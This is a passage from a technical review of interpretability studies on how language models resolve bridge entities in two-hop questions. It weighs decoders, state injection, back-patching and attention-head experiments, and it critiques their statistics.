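The decoder may also be unable to read information that is present. When Shi used a lens on Qwen2.5-7B, authors' names almost never ranked near the top at the end of a description. But in the direct comparison of states, before any fine-tuning, the state at the end of a description was closer to the state for the correct entity than to the state for a particular wrong one in 77% of the questions, where chance would give 50%. These were different questions from those used with the lens, and being closer to the correct entity is an easy test to pass. Still, the state evidently carried information about the entity at a depth where the lens showed almost no names.

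Classifiers could provide another check. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* found that hidden states at names separate different entities almost linearly in early layers, even after compression to 20 dimensions. A researcher could fit a classifier to names and apply it to descriptions. Failure would again be ambiguous, because a description may put the same information in a different format. Ye and colleagues tried to encourage a model to keep its bridge entities decodable, and it did so at first but quickly stopped.

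Biran and colleagues and Yang and colleagues describe their decoding rates as lower bounds on how often the model represents the bridge, but it is safer to treat them as rough estimates that could be too high or too low. Decoders can miss a bridge that the model represents, which lowers the rate, and with thousands of attempts per question, chance hits can raise it.

A short calculation shows how little a negative result can mean. Let $p$ be the prior probability that the model resolved the phrase. Let $s$ be the chance of a hit if it did, and $f$ the chance of a hit if it didn't. Then

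$$P(\text{resolved} \mid \text{no hit}) = \frac{(1-s)\,p}{(1-s)\,p + (1-f)(1-p)}$$

With $p = 50\%$, $s = 30\%$ and $f = 5\%$, a hit raises the probability that the first hop was resolved to 86%, but a miss lowers it only to 42%. If $s$ were 90%, a miss would lower it to about 10%. The state at "John Lennon" gives a rough estimate of the test's sensitivity. If the decoder finds his attributes there 90% of the time, at the same layer and with the same prompts, their absence at the description is more informative. Even then, it would show only that the description doesn't produce a state like the one at the name, and the model could still have reached Yoko Ono by another route.

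## Whether the second hop uses the enriched state

The model's answer "Yoko Ono" may not depend on the state at the end of "the performer of Imagine", even if that state contains many of Lennon's attributes. A decoder shows what someone can read from a vector, but the later layers may get their information elsewhere.

### Why decodable information may go unused

A model that can recall the answer from the question as a whole doesn't need the enriched state. *Layer-Order Inversion* cites earlier work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions after researchers had removed the first-hop fact. The information can also arrive too late for the layers that would have used it.

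The enriched state can also be in a form that the second hop can't use. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that this can happen in a simplified model that learns both single hops but can't combine them. The vector the model produces for the bridge entity is nearly orthogonal to the vector it needs as input to the second hop. Adding training examples that link the two forms of the entity solves the problem.

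Shi found something similar in real models. While fine-tuning them on changed facts, Shi pulled the state at the end of a description towards different targets and kept everything else the same. The models answered 62–71% of the two-hop questions that depended on the new fact when the target was the state that the original model forms on reading the new entity's name, but only 22–23% when it was the vector that makes the model output that name. Ordinary fine-tuning did better than the second target, at 30%. A lens should find the name very easily in a state trained towards that second target, so finding a name with a lens is poor evidence that the second hop can use it.

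To find out whether a model uses a state, a researcher has to change it and look at the answer. For example, they could overwrite the state at the end of "the performer of Imagine" with one for David Bowie and measure the effect on the name of his wife, Iman:

$$\Delta = \log P(\text{Iman} \mid h \leftarrow h_{\text{Bowie}}) - \log P(\text{Iman} \mid h)$$

If the answer changes from "Yoko Ono" to "Iman", the later layers must have taken the person's identity from that state. A drop in the probability of "Yoko Ono" alone would be weaker evidence, because almost any damage to the state could cause it.

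Even this would show only that the model uses the identity. Liverpool and Julia play no part in finding a spouse, so they matter only as evidence of whom the state represents. To show that the second hop uses a stored fact, an experiment would have to change that fact alone, and none of the experiments below do this.

### Giving a description the state of a name

Shi's main test replaces the description's state with one that certainly represents the right entity:

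1. Run the unedited model on a neutral sentence, such as "This is about John Lennon", and copy the state at the end of the name after some layer.
2. Run it on the two-hop question and overwrite the state at the end of the description, at the same layer, with the copy.
3. Let the model complete the answer.

The first four rows of this table come from 200 two-hop chains for each Qwen model and 120 for Llama. Shi did not use these chains in the later tests.

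| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no injection | 6% | 3% | 4% |
| Best accuracy with injection | 20% | 26% | 20% |
| Accuracy with the name written in the question | 34% | 33% | 22% |
| Layers where injection works best | 2–10 | 0–10 | 6–12 |
| Layer from which the model no longer needs the description's last token | 24 | 18 | 26 |

All the accuracies are low, partly because Shi didn't check that the models knew the second fact. Still, injection reaches roughly 60–90% of the accuracy of writing the name, though injecting at late layers hardly helps.

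A less enriched state is therefore more useful than the most enriched one. Injection already works at layer 2 of Qwen2.5, where the model has had little chance to add facts to a name. A late state should contain many more facts, but it arrives after the second hop has started. Most likely, an early injection identifies the entity, and the remaining layers look up the facts about it.

The last row of the table comes from a different experiment, which used 242–277 correctly answered chains per model. Shi blocked all later tokens from attending to the last token of the description, starting at a chosen layer. In Qwen2.5, 99% of the answers stayed correct when the block began at layer 24, and 86% when it began at layer 22. Shi concludes that the second hop reads its bridge entity over a range of layers that starts in the middle of the model and ends late.

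In the same experiment, blocking attention to the description's last token from early layers onwards removed only 40–48% of the correct answers, so more than half survived with little or no access to that token. In those cases the model may have used other words of the description or recalled the answer directly, and it probably did not need an enriched state at the last token.

Shi also tried injection on 213 chains of facts that the unedited models had learned in their original training, with each chain written as an unfinished sentence. Injection raised accuracy from 51% to 68% in Qwen2.5, from 43% to 57% in Llama-3 and from 45% to 58% in Qwen3. Evidently, describing an entity often works less well than naming it, even for facts from the model's original training.

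Some of that gain could come from the injected state supplying first-hop facts that the model didn't know, but this probably doesn't explain all of it. On 758 questions about authors, limited to works whose authors Qwen2.5 could apparently name, injection at layer 8 still raised accuracy from 27% to 39%.

Shi then fitted a single linear map from description states to name states on half of the authors, but it didn't help with the other half. Such a map might have worked if description states contained the same information as name states in a consistently different format. More likely, the difference varies between entities, or description states lack some of the information.

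### How far a description is from a name

Shi measures the gap directly. Let $h_t(d)$ be the state at the end of description $d$ after layer $t$, and let $e_t(o)$ be the state that the unedited model forms at the end of the name of entity $o$. The distance is

$$D_t = \frac{\lVert h_t(d) - e_t(o) \rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o) \rVert^2}$$

Identical states have a distance of 0, and a vector of zeros has a distance of 1.

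If the new fact is that someone is a citizen of Japan, the distance is measured from "the country she is a citizen of" to "Japan". Before fine-tuning, when the description still referred to the old country, the median distance to the new one in Qwen2.5 at layer 24 was 0.70. After ordinary fine-tuning, it rose slightly to 0.79. *CaKE* (2025) proposes a method that also trains on practice questions written to exercise multi-hop reasoning. With that method, the distance was 0.82.

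Shi's own method, LEGIBLE, reduced it to 0.16 by adding the distance to the training loss. A small distance is therefore partly built in, although Shi measured it on the test questions, about three quarters of which used descriptions that didn't appear in training. It is more informative that accuracy improved as the distance fell. This table shows the effect of giving the extra term more weight:

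| Weight of the extra term | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance at layer 24 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Two-hop accuracy | 30% | 51% | 63% | 66% | 71% | 69% |

For comparison, the unedited model answered 54% of the corresponding questions about its original facts.

The extra training could have changed something else that helps with two-hop questions, so Shi altered the state alone. In Qwen2.5 models with ordinary fine-tuning or one of the rival methods, injecting the new entity's state raised accuracy on the unfinished sentences from 21–28% to 54–55%. Injecting the state of the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. In models trained with a version of LEGIBLE, putting the old entity's state back lowered accuracy from 51–53% to 12–31%. These results are strong evidence that, for many of these questions, the second hop uses the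 state at the description.

The models often answered incorrectly even when the description's state was closer to the new entity than to the old one. With ordinary fine-tuning and two similar methods, they correctly answered 36–45% of the questions where this held for most of the window, compared with 14–24% of the others.

### Moving a later state to an earlier layer

Biran and colleagues introduced back-patching, which uses only the question's own states, whereas injection uses a state from outside the question. They argue that the model fails because it resolves "the performer of Imagine" too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the knowledge needed to find the spouse. They therefore copied a token's state from a later layer, ran the same question again, and put the copy at an earlier layer of the same token, which gave the model more layers to answer the question.

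They tried this on questions that the models got wrong despite knowing both facts:

| Model | Fixed by a patch at the end of the description | Fixed by a patch at the end of the question |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% |

These figures count a question as fixed if any one of many attempts succeeds, as in the search for the bridge entity's name, so they are not accuracies. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of layers to try. If an arbitrary disturbance produced the right answer once in a thousand independent attempts, 39% of the questions would count as fixed by luck, or 96% with the 3,160 pairs of an 80-layer model. The real attempts aren't independent, so the inflation is smaller, but nobody can tell from these figures how much smaller.

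Biran and colleagues also report that back-patching preserved 100% of the correct answers. This means little under the same rule, since moving a state down by one layer will often change nothing. They acknowledge that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions unless someone can choose the layers in advance.

The layers where patching worked best only partly fit the explanation that the model resolves the first hop too late. At the end of the question, the best patches in LLaMA 2 13B moved states from upper layers to lower ones, as expected if the model needs more layers to finish. At the end of the description, the best source layers were low, but this explanation would lead one to expect useful states to come from later layers. These patches may instead have given the model a second attempt at the first hop.

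The chain-of-thought Patchscope of Ghandeharioun and colleagues has the same problem. For the prompt "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script", they ran Vicuna 13B on the description of the company alone, copied the state at its end, and patched it in at the last token of "The current CEO of". The model then only had to name the CEO of whatever the patched state represented. On 46 questions whose separate hops the model could answer, accuracy was 50% with patching, 19.57% with the ordinary question, and 35.71% with "Let's think step by step" added.

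Here too, any combination of source and target layers could count as a success, and a 40-layer model has 1,600 of them. Each of the other two methods had one attempt. The comparison is also unfair to step-by-step reasoning, because the model could write only 20 tokens, which is barely enough to state one fact and then the answer. The sample is tiny as well: 50% is 23 questions and 19.57% is 9. (No whole number of questions out of 46 gives 35.71%, but 15 out of 42 does, so that baseline may have covered fewer questions.)

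A fair test would fix the pair of layers in advance, count the correct answers that the patch makes wrong, and include a state from a contrast prompt. *Auto-Patching* (2025) partly meets this standard by reporting accuracy for fixed settings. With source and target five layers apart, accuracy was highest for source layers 10–12. The choice could also be learned in training. *Back Attention* (2025) adds a component that lets a lower layer attend to the states of higher layers from a first run. A one-layer model with this component and a two-layer model with nearly twice as many parameters both learned faster than an ordinary one-layer model.

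### Models trained on multi-hop facts

When researchers train a model from scratch on invented facts, they know which facts it has seen and in what combinations. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on questions with up to four hops, such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?" The four-hop model needed about two million training questions to learn the task.

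They first trained linear probes to identify each bridge entity from the hidden states. The probes succeeded only at the last token before the answer and recovered little at the end of "Jennifer", where the description is already complete. A test for enrichment at the end of the description would therefore have suggested that the model resolves no bridge entities, although it answers nearly every question correctly.

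Next, they replaced the last token's state at one layer with the state from another question in which only one entity in the chain differed. Changing the first bridge entity lowered the probability of the right answer most at layer 1 and had little effect at higher layers. Changing the second had its main effect at layers 2 and 3, and changing later entities had its main effect at successively higher layers. This model therefore uses its bridge entities, each for only a few layers.

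Yao and colleagues also prove that the number of layers $L$ must grow in proportion to the number of hops $k$, provided that attention doesn't depend on which entity the question names:

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

Here $p$ is the number of bits per value, $d$ is the width of the vectors and $H$ is the number of attention heads. For a small GPT-2 with 16-bit values, the formula gives a minimum of 0.000003 layers for four hops, so it doesn't help explain why a real model would run out of layers on a two-hop question.

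*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) found a similar window in models that work through a series of hidden steps before they answer, though the tasks were short sequences of operations instead of facts. Swapping in an intermediate state from another problem before the first hidden step made the model give the other problem's answer 90.1% of the time. The same swap at the fifth step worked 0.5% of the time.

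*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* gives the clearest case of an enriched state that the second hop doesn't use. Its eight-layer model was trained on 40,000 single facts, 38,000 of which also appeared in two-hop training questions. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions when the second fact was one of those 38,000, but it stayed near chance when the second fact was one of the other 2,000, even though it knew those facts too.

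By late in training, states for the same entity from different facts had become largely interchangeable, including those from the smaller group, so the bridge entity's state wasn't the cause. Replacing the state with noise ruined the answers, so the model did depend on it.

The researchers trace the failure to the upper layers. When the model reads a single fact, its lower layers find the answer by layer 5, so the upper layers only have to convert it into output. They never learn to apply the fact's relation to an entity that arrives as a hidden state. Consistent with this, a linear map predicts the final state from layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions.

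Training the upper layers on the missing facts, with hidden states as input, improved the results substantially. Running the same four layers twice, which feeds the model's intermediate states back in as input, also improved them substantially. Accuracy rose from near chance to 97% when only the second fact came from the smaller group and 84% when both did. The cosine similarity between the bridge entity's state at layer 5 and its ordinary state at layer 1 rose from about 0 to 0.81. With natural-language questions built from Wikidata, a looped model reached 79% and 66%.

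Large pretrained models may not fail this way, since they are trained on facts in far more varied contexts. But the result shows that the second hop can fail even when the bridge entity is easy to decode and appears early enough to be used.

### Attention heads that carry the bridge

If the bridge entity forms at the description, attention has to bring it to the end of the question. *Bridge Routing Heads* looks for the heads that do this in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. It scores each head $h$ by its importance $I$ in three kinds of question:

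$$\text{score}(h) = z(I_{\text{first hop}}) + z(I_{\text{two-hop}}) - z(I_{\text{second hop}})$$

The function $z$ puts the three measurements on the same scale. A head scores high if it matters when the model has to infer the bridge entity, but not when the question names it. The researchers kept heads that scored high in all five languages they tested and discarded those whose removal didn't hurt the right answer. This left 70 of Llama's 5,120 heads and 42 of Qwen's.

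Jointly replacing the heads' outputs with averages lowered the log probability of the right answer by 0.84–2.07, which was 39–89 times the effect of doing the same to random heads from the same layers. In Korean, Llama's typical probability for the right answer fell from about 49% to 6%.

They also doubled the heads' outputs on questions that the model answered correctly in English but not in another language. This fixed 37–52% of the failures in Llama and 12–35% in Qwen, compared with averages of 10.2% and 5.4% for random heads. The result is more convincing than the back-patching figures because the researchers used the same heads and strength for every question. If a single arbitrary disturbance can fix one failure in ten, back-patching should fix many by chance, since it makes hundreds of attempts per question.

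The heads clearly matter for two-hop questions, but the evidence that they carry the bridge entity is weaker. Ranking heads by their importance in the two-hop questions alone gives almost the same order (correlation 0.96), so many of them may simply help to produce answers. The researchers used patching to look for the bridge entity only with a separate group of language-specific heads, and they decoded the whole layer's state there, not the head's own output.

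It is also unclear why strengthening the heads works. Their outputs were about equally strong, within roughly 1%, when the model succeeded and when it failed, which suggests that the failures were not due to a weak signal. The signal may have pointed in the wrong direction, or the rest of the model may have given it too little weight.

### Diagnosing a failed question

When the model can answer both hops separately but gets the combined question wrong, the enrichment may be absent, late, or present but unused. It can go unused in two ways. The table shows what each diagnosis predicts. The back-patch uses a pair of layers chosen in advance.

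| What went wrong | Attributes at the description | Injecting the name's state by the middle layers | Back-patching the description's own later state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment is absent | No more than with contrast prompts, at any layer | Fixes the answer | Doesn't help |
| Enrichment is late | More than with contrast prompts, but only in later layers | Fixes the answer | Fixes the answer |
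| Enrichment is present in an unusable form | More than with contrast prompts, early enough | Fixes the answer | Doesn't help |
| Enrichment is present but doesn't reach the end of the question | More than with contrast prompts, early enough | Helps little | Helps little |

Injection fixes the first three kinds of failure, so on its own it shows only that the rest of the model can do the second hop when given a good state. Checking the attributes distinguishes an absent state from an unusable one, and back-patching identifies late states. Two direct tests for the last kind of failure are strengthening the attention heads that carry the bridge entity and copying the state from the end of the description to the end of the question.

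*CaKE* made a similar comparison on data from Biran and colleagues. In failed questions where the bridge entity was detectable, it typically appeared late, at about layer 21 in Llama 3 and 13.5 in Qwen2.5. The researchers also separated failures by whether the model could use the same bridge entity when a different description led to it. If it could, back-patching tended to work better, which they attribute to a weak signal. If it failed with every description, copying the state to the end of the question usually worked better. This suggests that two-hop failures don't all have the same cause.

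The model may also answer wrongly without using the state at the description, by trying to recall the answer directly and recalling the wrong one. Blocking attention to the description's last token would test this. If the wrong answer stays the same, the state probably didn't contribute to it. Biran and colleagues blocked attention from the question's last token to the description's last token, seven layers at a time, and also looked for the bridge entity at the question's last token. In 71–97% of questions, at least one of these methods detected information passing between the two tokens. But for wrong answers, they counted any change in the generated text, which could come from losing the song's title as easily as from losing Lennon. Injecting Bowie's state would be more specific, because a model that relies on the state at the description should then name Bowie's wife, or at least make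 a mistake about Bowie.
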